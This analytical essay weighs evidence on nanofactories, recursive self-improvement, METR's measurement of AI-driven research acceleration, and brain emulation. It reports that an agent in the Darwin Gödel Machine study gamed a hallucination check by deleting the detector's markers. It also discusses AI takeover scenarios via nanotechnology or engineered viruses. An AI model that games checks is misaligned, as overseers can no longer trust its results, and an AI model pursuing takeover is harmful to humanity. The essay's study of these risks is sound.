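The physicist Richard Jones makes this distinction in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He agrees that cells show that sophisticated nanoscale machines are possible in principle, but notes that cells use quite different design principles from scaled-down mechanical engineering. At that scale, surfaces stick together strongly and heat shakes everything. Jones thinks Drexler's supporters seriously underestimate the trouble this will cause for rigid machinery, especially outside a cold vacuum. Evolution has had billions of years to find designs that tolerate the shaking or use it, as when a protein folds into shape partly because of it.

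Jones found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*, but he complains that many vital components are still "black boxes" and that a huge gap separates present technology from the proposed machines. Even the supporters disagree about how to cross that gap. Drexler would begin with soft machines like those in cells and use them to build harder ones, though Jones says it is unclear how to get from soft to hard. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who extended Drexler's work, wanted to start with diamond.

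The National Research Council reached a similar verdict in 2006. Its committee said that Drexler's arguments use accepted science, and it did not call his machines impossible. But it found the ideas hard to evaluate because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. Nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. The committee added that showing a structure to be stable "does not tell one how to build it", and that building these structures would require tools that did not yet exist. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the models to real systems. Anyone who had believed Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible should have raised their q after reading the report, but it gave nobody a reason to raise r.

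### Ten months with diamond

Freitas and Merkle had already begun an informal project, the Nanofactory Collaboration, that grew to about 25 people by 2010. Its page *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a machine, possibly small enough to fit on a desk, that would take in a simple fuel such as propane and make diamond-like products in bulk. According to the page, people could also make molecular factories from DNA or protein, but those factories couldn't build anything nearly as strong.

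The central technique was mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by pressing molecules together in chosen positions. A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the project's history in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). According to that review, the collaboration planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then use it to assemble complex structures, then run many assembly lines in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. The collaboration expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

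By 2023 the collaboration had not completed the first step. The missed date is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the timetable assumed ideal funding, which the collaboration put at $1 million to $5 million a year. It had about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, counting donated time and equipment.

The laboratory results are better evidence. Almost everyone in the collaboration worked on theory, except the team of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had begun as a critic of the idea. His team used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very sharp tip. Moriarty told titotal that after ten months of work on diamond they had "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images.

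One reason was that the last few atoms of the tip keep changing. On silicon, an experimenter can restore the tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare. Because the team couldn't see the diamond clearly, calculations about the best tool for placing carbon on it were of little use to them. They switched to silicon, where they used the tip to flip pairs of atoms between two positions.

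titotal judged the field "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone ever builds them. (Supporters had been much more hopeful. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010.) titotal also defended the collaboration as honest research on a very hard problem, and allowed that somebody might revive it.

### Carbon on silicon

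In May 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported that it had placed carbon on silicon by mechanosynthesis. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) lists both Freitas and Merkle as authors.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally reads a surface by measuring a tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. The experiment inverted this arrangement, using molecules standing on a flat surface as the tips and a flat silicon chip above them as the workpiece. Each tool molecule had a cage-like body with three legs and, on top, a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine cap.

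Hydrogen covered the chip. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms with a pulse of voltage, which left two reactive silicon atoms. They stripped the iodine from a tool molecule and switched off the voltage. Then they lowered the chip towards the tool and raised it again, bringing it 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time, until the tool's carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip back, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke, and the two carbon atoms stayed on the chip.

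This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team placed nine pairs (18 atoms) in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of one already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. Building two such chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. If failures are independent, the whole sequence should work about 70 per cent of the time.

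Cowie and colleagues identified the structures mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations, a method that has misled experts before. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) describes how several groups, including Moriarty's, thought they had imaged the weak hydrogen bonds between molecules, when the lines they saw were produced by a flexible molecule on the microscope's tip. Cowie and colleagues have further evidence, because over hundreds of attempts each tool's appearance changed in the same way when it lost its carbon. However, their image of the four-atom chain lacks one feature that the simulation predicts, which they attribute to limited resolution.

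The result counts against Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together mostly gives the wrong reaction. This tool gives the right reaction more than 90% of the time without fingers or water. But Smalley was right that the surroundings matter. On bare, unprepared silicon, the same kind of transfer gave a wide range of products. Smalley's list now has a few well-tested entries, all for carbon on one kind of silicon surface at 4 kelvin (−269 °C). By the formula for jitter, parts at that temperature stray about one-ninth as far as they would at room temperature.

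### From eighteen atoms to a gram

At 93 per cent a step, the chance that 100 steps in a row all succeed is

0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07 per cent. A builder who had to start again after every mistake would need about 1,400 tries to get one perfect structure. If every mistake could instead be spotted and undone, 100 successful steps would take only about 108 attempts. The ability to repair errors therefore matters more than a few extra points of reliability. Some repairs already exist for silicon. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe how two other groups learned to put a single hydrogen atom back on the surface, after Nottingham had tried and failed.

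Speed is a worse problem. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, or 2.5 × 10²² pairs. The table shows how long placing them all would take, assuming no errors.

| Placements per second by each device | Number of devices | Time for one gram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 × 10¹⁴ years |
| 1 million | 1 | 800 million years |
| 1 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | about a day |
| 1 million | 3 × 10¹¹ | about a day |

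The first figure is nearly 60,000 times the age of the universe. No company will make 3 × 10¹⁷ microscopes, so the devices would have to make each other. Starting from one device, 58 doublings would be enough.

How long that takes depends on how fast each device works. Suppose a device contains a billion carbon atoms. At one placement a second, it would take 16 years to copy itself, and 58 doublings would take more than 900 years. At Drexler's million placements a second, a copy would take about eight minutes. Only 38 doublings would be needed, because each device does more work, and they would take about five hours. So the prediction that nanofactories would transform the world within days depends on Drexler being right about speed as well as possibility. It also depends on the machines being reliable. For an even chance of building a billion-atom device without a mistake, the error rate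 would have to be about one in 700 million, compared with about one in 15 for CBN's single placements. Spare parts and repair could relax that requirement a good deal, but nobody knows by how much.

CBN's method also uses up a new tool molecule for every pair of carbon atoms. Building a gram of carbon this way would consume well over ten grams of tools, which chemists make with ordinary chemistry. Nobody has yet used mechanosynthesis to make or refill one of these tools, which has to happen before the machines can copy themselves.

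### Diamondoid bacteria and the case for AI risk

Molecular nanotechnology entered the AI debate largely through Yudkowsky. His essay "AGI Ruin" (2022) described how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, might kill everyone. A first stage made of biological molecules would build tiny, harder machines, which would then build "diamondoid bacteria". These would run on sunlight, copy themselves from elements in the air, ride the jet stream around the world, get into people's blood and strike on a timer. titotal, who quotes the passage, traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and found no scientist who used it.

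Yudkowsky presents this scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because he reasons that something smarter than him would think of something better. Drexler also spoke of lower bounds, but he meant the performance that physics allows. Drexler's kind of bound does not establish Yudkowsky's without further argument, because a superintelligence in a hurry also has to discover a working design, get equipment and finish before anyone stops it. If those steps would take it 30 years, the scenario is not a lower bound on what it could do in one year.

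The scenario also requires more than Drexler calculated. A desktop nanofactory gets fuel, electricity and cooling from its owner, but a free-living machine has to collect its own carbon and energy, move about, and survive inside a human body. Ordinary bacteria, taken together, do all of these things, so cells show that machines with these abilities are possible, but not whether they can be made of diamondoid.

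The general case for AI risk doesn't depend on molecular nanotechnology. An AI that wanted to do great harm might use an engineered disease, and in the story in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI cripples humanity with a virus. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, conceded in a reply to titotal's post that if nanotechnology took superintelligences ten years or longer, they would probably have better ways of taking over.

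The idea that everyone might die at the same moment without warning does depend on nanotechnology, or something like it. An AI without it would need people or robots to keep its power stations running, which might give governments time to notice and respond. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and that a fifth of that chance involves nanotechnology. If they learned that nanotechnology was impossible, they should lower their estimate to no less than 8 per cent, and should lower it less if the AI would choose another method instead.

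Kokotajlo gave an 80 per cent chance that a self-copying diamond nanofactory is possible at all, and a 95 per cent chance if it could use any material. He guessed that superintelligences had a 50 per cent chance of producing some very powerful machine of this kind, but only a 5 per cent chance of producing a diamond one. Dividing these forecasts by his values of q gives an r of about 0.53 for any material and 0.06 for diamond. titotal gave diamond nanofactories at most a 10 per cent chance of being possible, but was more than 95 per cent sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist. Both accept that physics allows something better than cells, but they disagree about whether a million cooperating superintelligences could find and build it within a few years.

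### What intelligence can replace

titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck. Physicists can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for systems of this size, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Someone also has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why yesterday's experiment failed. Kokotajlo replied that the AIs would do all the thinking and use humans only as hands, and that with an obedient country at their disposal they could build an automated laboratory in a year or two.

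AI can already do some of the manual work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to drag carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface with a microscope tip. One program finds the molecules in an image. Another chooses the voltage, current and speed for each move, and learns from a reward that increases as the molecule gets closer to its target. The system arranged 37 molecules in a pattern that makes the electrons in the copper behave as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

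AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that this took about 900 iterations over 25 hours, or roughly 24 iterations per molecule. The article describes the system as working without a human operator, but later reports that someone still had to repair the tip. The task was also much easier than CBN's, because the molecules slid along a flat surface at about 10 kelvin and the system did not have to build upwards or form strong new bonds.

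The Oak Ridge system required some information that no theory could supply. When the researchers changed the tip, they had to collect more data and train the system again. They also had to arrange some molecules by hand and measure the result to discover that their scanner read distances about 11 per cent too short. A superintelligence would presumably think to check the scanner, but it would still need a physical measurement to find the error.

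Theory was little help with the central step of mechanosynthesis either. titotal describes two simulations of a tool that Freitas, Merkle and others designed to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In the first, the tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five. In a later, more advanced one, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. For CBN's tool, Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon, at 5.200 against 5.139 electronvolts. Anyone going by those numbers alone would have expected the carbon to leave with the tool at least half the time, but it nearly always stayed on the silicon. A better theorist might have predicted this, but an error of a tenth of an electronvolt might also have led them to predict the opposite.

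In mathematics, the AI systems that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis could check every line on a computer, but running a simulation of a nanofactory a million times will not reveal a wrong assumption in it about how two surfaces stick.

Suppose a nanofactory requires 1,000 experiments, each of which takes a day and depends on the result of the one before. The work would take nearly three years, however fast the AI thinks. An AI that chose better experiments and needed only 100 would finish in just over three months. Running many microscopes at once would also help, but only with experiments that don't depend on each other's results. Kokotajlo thinks an estimate of the number of experiments needed should span many powers of ten, and on present evidence that seems right.

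Moriarty's group is now studying the same problem in the laboratory. Alonso Perez and colleagues ask how close AI control of the tip could bring us to Drexler's nanofactory, and they are training their own system to move caesium atoms. They have also built a three-atom copper cluster by lowering atoms onto each other from the tip, and have tentative evidence of a four-atom cluster that isn't flat. In their experience, though, the tip often drops a clump of atoms after depositing a single one, and a run of reliable single-atom deposits is "the exception rather than the norm".

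## Recursive self-improvement: from a possible loop to a measured rate

AI researchers run almost all their experiments on computers, while anyone building a nanofactory has to wait for experiments on real surfaces. An AI system that became good at research could therefore do much of the work of building its successor. If the successor were better at research too, it could build a better one still. Many of the fastest forecasts about AI rely on this loop, called recursive self-improvement, and by late 2026 people had begun to measure it.

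I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the war, described the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.

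Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

The third step is reasonable. People designed the first machine, so a better designer could presumably improve on it, unless people had already found the best possible design. But the improvements might be tiny. If the first improvement is worth 10 points and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, the machines get better forever but never gain more than 20 points in total.

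The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised this objection in 2016. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. That is true, but this series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ to pass 100. At one improvement a month, passing 10 would take about a thousand years.

Chalmers filled the gap with an extra premise, the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, machines are almost 14,000 times better after a hundred rounds. That takes about eight years if a generation lasts a month, and a thousand years if it lasts a decade. Good's argument should therefore change the beliefs of people who think a machine can never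 outdo its designers, but it doesn't establish how fast machines would improve.

### Proving a change or testing it

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program, which he called the Gödel machine, in full mathematical detail. Like Hutter's AIXI, it is an ideal agent, but an ordinary computer could run it.

The machine starts with a program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. The axioms for these proofs describe the machine's hardware and code, what is known about its environment, and its goal. The second program looks for a proof that replacing some of the machine's code now would achieve more of the goal than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The machine can rewrite any part of its code this way, including the proof searcher. If the axioms are true, it can't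 get stuck with an improvement that looks good only in the short run, because each proof compares making the change now with waiting for a better one.

Nobody has turned this into a useful self-improving system. An engineer can test in an afternoon whether a neural network learns better with slightly larger adjustments at each step, but she has no idea how to prove it, and nobody has the axioms about the real world that such a proof would need. Schmidhuber acknowledged that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful changes can't be proved useful at all. His basic method of finding proofs is another exhaustive search, this time through possible programs. AI systems that prove hard theorems could now help with the search, but they can't supply the missing axioms. The design guarantees only that the machine will never make a change it can't justify, so a machine that never changes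 anything would also meet the guarantee.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, replaces the proofs with tests. It improves coding agents, each made up of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, shows it records of its failures, and has it rewrite its own program. The new agent then attempts a set of coding problems and joins the archive if it still works.

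After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files, for example, and had learned to make several attempts and compare them. When Zhang and colleagues kept the agent doing the rewriting the same throughout, performance improved less. This is good evidence that the agents' earlier changes made them at least a little better at making further improvements.

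The loop was small, though, because the language model never changed and the system could only find better ways of using it. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. An agent can also score well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. When the researchers asked for agents that didn't make up the results of tools they had never run, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers their detector relied on.

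### When each improvement speeds up the next

Better software does more research, which speeds up the loop, but each further improvement is usually harder to find, which slows it down. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) analyses these two effects with a model in which AI does all AI research.

Let software quality mean how much research AI can do on a fixed set of chips. Let d be the number of times quality doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. To double quality, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d), so each doubling needs 2^(1/d) times as much new effort as the last. But software that is twice as good supplies the effort twice as fast. Each doubling of quality therefore takes

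2^(1/d) / 2 = 2^(1/d − 1)

times as long as the one before. If d is above 1, progress speeds up. If d is below 1, it slows down, although every generation still helps to build a better one.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| d | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
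|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 512 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3 years 2 months |
| 2.0 | 71% | 1 year 8 months |

With d at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 55 months. No real software can do that, since physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, so the formula must fail before then. With d at 0.7, no finite period would hold infinitely many doublings, yet Good's argument is equally sound in both cases.

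Comparing past growth in software quality with past growth in research effort overstates d, because AI companies also bought many more chips over the same years, and researchers used them to test ideas. If software quality had doubled every 10 months while total research effort doubled every 12, the comparison would give a d of 1.2, but some of the software gains would have come from the chips.

The model's most serious omission is computing power, which researchers need to run the experiments that show which of their ideas work. Economists often model output that depends equally on two inputs as the square root of their product. If research depends on labour and computing power in this way, doubling the labour on a fixed number of chips raises research output by only 41 per cent. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/d − 1/2) times as long as the last. With d still at 1.2, that is 26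 per cent longer, so a loop that would have exploded slows down, and ten doublings take about 17 years. Progress accelerates only if d is above 2. This may be too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

Eth and Davidson consider another possible bottleneck, the time it takes to train a new model. If training always takes three months and d is 1.2, progress would run into this limit after six doublings, or a little over two years, and then continue at one doubling every three months. That rules out infinite progress in 55 months, but it is still a sixteenfold improvement every year.

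### Chollet and Thorstad

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, disputed Good's argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, tools, other people and a culture, so a brain can't make itself much cleverer on its own. He added that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed a mind better than their own, and that civilisation as a whole, not any individual, slowly does that sort of work.

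This is a good objection to stories about a single program that rewrites itself in isolation. It is much weaker when applied to a company that runs thousands of copies of a model and gives them access to the company's code, computers, past results and staff, because those copies have most of what Chollet says a lone brain lacks.

He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist. Science produces instruments and methods that make more science possible, yet he judged that it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while its resources have grown exponentially. Yudkowsky replied the same year that the brains doing the science hadn't changed. A better telescope helps astronomers, but it doesn't produce more astronomers or cleverer ones. In terms of the model, research in most sciences gets harder while the results add little to the supply of researchers, so we can't tell from the history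 of science how a loop that produces researchers would run.

The philosopher David Thorstad's objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) bear more directly on d. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, with computer chips as one example. Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as much research by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

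But the same example shows that d can stay high even as ideas get much harder to find. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so d was about 5. The pace of improvement stayed steady because people did the research, and their numbers grew slowly. The same calculation for the productivity of the whole American economy gives a d of about a third. Thorstad is right that research gets harder, but d is above 1 in some of the fields in his evidence and below 1 in others, and it isn't obvious which of them AI software resembles.

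Thorstad also doubts that better components produce proportionally more intelligence. Chess programs, for instance, gained rating points at a fairly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in odds. A better form of the objection is that the model assumes software twice as good does twice as much useful research, which could be false.

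His third worry is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part. The reply is that knowing a bottleneck exists isn't enough to work out how much the process could speed up before reaching it, so we have to measure that.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff, and that METR takes no payment for such work.

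The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can check, which excludes work such as deciding which research question deserves the next six months.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure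 were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right and progress has exactly doubled, it would have sped up only about 1.2-fold without AI's help. The public can't check this guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is sustaining the faster pace. (Cotra, whose 2020 forecast relied on brain-sized models, now works at METR, but she neither worked on this assessment nor saw the unredacted version.) According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop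 further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have got a one-off boost from reasoning models, about a year after OpenAI did. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. He points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's progress didn't change then, but it sped up by a similar amount in late 2025.

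A finding by Epoch AI fits this explanation. Three of the four measures of progress it examined show acceleration, and two straight lines best describe those three, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

A new training method that speeds up progress once should produce a steeper straight line, while a self-reinforcing loop should produce a line that keeps getting steeper. One year of noisy data can't distinguish the two well. METR accepted that things other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. The redacted evidence might settle the matter if it is as good as METR suggests. For now, outsiders should be more confident that Anthropic's progress sped up than that AI caused the speedup.

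### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning shows how much the other inputs matter.

AI progress comes from more computing power for training and from better software. If both used to contribute equally, doubling the pace of progress through software alone means going from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3, so software must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute twice as much as computing power, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. She then assumes that research depends equally on labour and experiments, as in the square-root rule, so labour must grow by the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping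 up the pace takes still more labour. She estimates that labour must grow about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

If these numbers are right, a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles progress. AI is contributing far more than most forecasters expected, but most of the gain is lost because progress also depends on computing power.

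Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon do all the research on AI, because AI already helps more than he had realised and is improving faster. He has moved only moderately towards the view that progress will then keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. A doubling of progress refutes the economists who thought that a shortage of computing power would hold back progress almost at once, but he says it could still do so later, which he always found the most plausible version of the argument. In a revised post six days later, he added that the first of these updates depends on taking METR's report at face value.

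Davidson's distinction seems right. Anyone whose forecast relied on AI being of little use to AI researchers should change it a lot. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who already expected a doubling has learned much less. Nobody knows yet whether the loop will lead to runaway improvement.

### OpenAI's research tasks

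OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures something narrower, the share of research tasks that its agents complete without human help. Its main result, as given by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is that the agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code for running finished models. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of agents a day.

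Doubling the success rate in seven months is impressive, but it doesn't mean that research became twice as fast. Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, and agents did 46 per cent of them instantly. She would have 54 per cent of the work left and would finish the whole job 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast, which is far less than a tenfold speedup.

The comparison is rough. Agents can also help with tasks they don't finish alone, and they may run experiments that no person would have had time for, but someone has to find out which 46 per cent of the results are good. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they tend to hand over harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate could fall while the agents become more useful.

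In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI said that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. It added that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

### A sudden fall in prediction error

OpenAI also published data about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is the key to understanding progress in AI. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

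*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models released since 2022, which OpenAI measured on its own code that it kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, perplexity went from falling by 2 per cent a year to falling by 14 per cent.

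In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who writes as gw gives a mundane explanation for the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, improvements that would normally have arrived one by one arrived together, which made the earlier slope unusually flat and the later one unusually steep. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat. It accounts for the timing, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI research at OpenAI had become seven times faster.

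The measure also misses a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 is nearly three years newer and far more capable. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

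On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

The prediction loss of OpenAI's models broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but their scores on capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning. METR presented the hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Whatever the reason, better prediction doesn't translate into better performance at any fixed rate.

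### Why none of this gives a value for d

Calculating d requires the growth rates of software quality and total research effort, both separated from growth in computing power. METR's figure is in points on an index, and nobody knows how many points correspond to a doubling of useful research. OpenAI's task figure covers only one part of research effort. The loss figure covers only one part of software quality, and it reflects bigger training runs as well as better methods.

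We can't use Cotra's tenfold estimate to calculate how much progress labour produces either, because that would be circular. She derived the estimate from the doubling of progress by assuming how labour and computing power combine. The twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff doesn't have this problem, but it is based on people's impressions of their own productivity.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, was the most direct attempt and came out just before METR's assessment. It distinguishes two ways AI can speed up AI research. More capable systems can take over a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient ones can do more work per chip on the tasks they have already taken over. In his model, with chips and human labour fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough, and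 rapid improvement in one can't make up for too little in the other.

Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is right on the borderline. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, progress took off in 49 per cent of the runs. This is close to even odds, so it gives little indication of whether progress will take off. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

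Companies could reduce it by publishing how much computing power they need each year to reach the same level of performance. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures for training compute and benchmark scores, the sort of data needed for such an estimate, but was not free to publish everything it saw.

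## Simulated brains and simulated worlds

A self-improvement loop needs something that can do research. AI companies are trying to train such a system, but in principle someone could instead copy a human researcher's brain in software. This is called whole brain emulation, and it would reproduce the brain's functions by modelling its parts and their connections. If it worked, a company could run thousands of copies of one good scientist. The idea assumes that a mind can run on a computer, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about whether we are living in a simulation.

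### Copying a brain without understanding it

The standard plan for emulation is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that came out of a workshop in Oxford. It has three steps:

1. Scan: preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope.
2. Interpret: use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses, identify the types of cell and estimate how each one behaves.
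3. Simulate: run the resulting model on a computer, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

None of these steps requires a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that the builders need only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Similarly, someone writing an emulator for an old games console has to know how its processor handles each instruction, but doesn't have to be good at the games. If brains are like this, engineers could build a working mind before psychologists understood how it thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the builders would need some understanding of what the parts do, to know which data matter and to test the result.

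Sandberg and Bostrom say that even if a computer can compute whatever a brain does, as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle implies, the computation may not be feasible. Feasibility depends largely on what they call scale separation. An engineer can predict what a computer chip will do from its logic operations, without following every electron, because the small-scale details hardly affect the large-scale behaviour. Turbulent water lacks this separation, since small eddies keep changing the large ones. If brains have it at some level, such as the synapse, an emulator can ignore everything below that level. If they are like turbulence at every level, the two say, emulation is infeasible.

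Most people at the workshop guessed that a model of individual neurons firing, perhaps with some of the chemistry inside them, would be enough. Two thought that less detail might do, and two others thought that early emulations might have to track the states of protein complexes. Nobody knew, but the roadmap listed how the project could fail and which experiments would test for those problems. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this an advantage over AI, where there was no clear measure of how far off success was. AI has since advanced much faster, so a project with clearer remaining steps can still take longer.

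### Forty years with the worm

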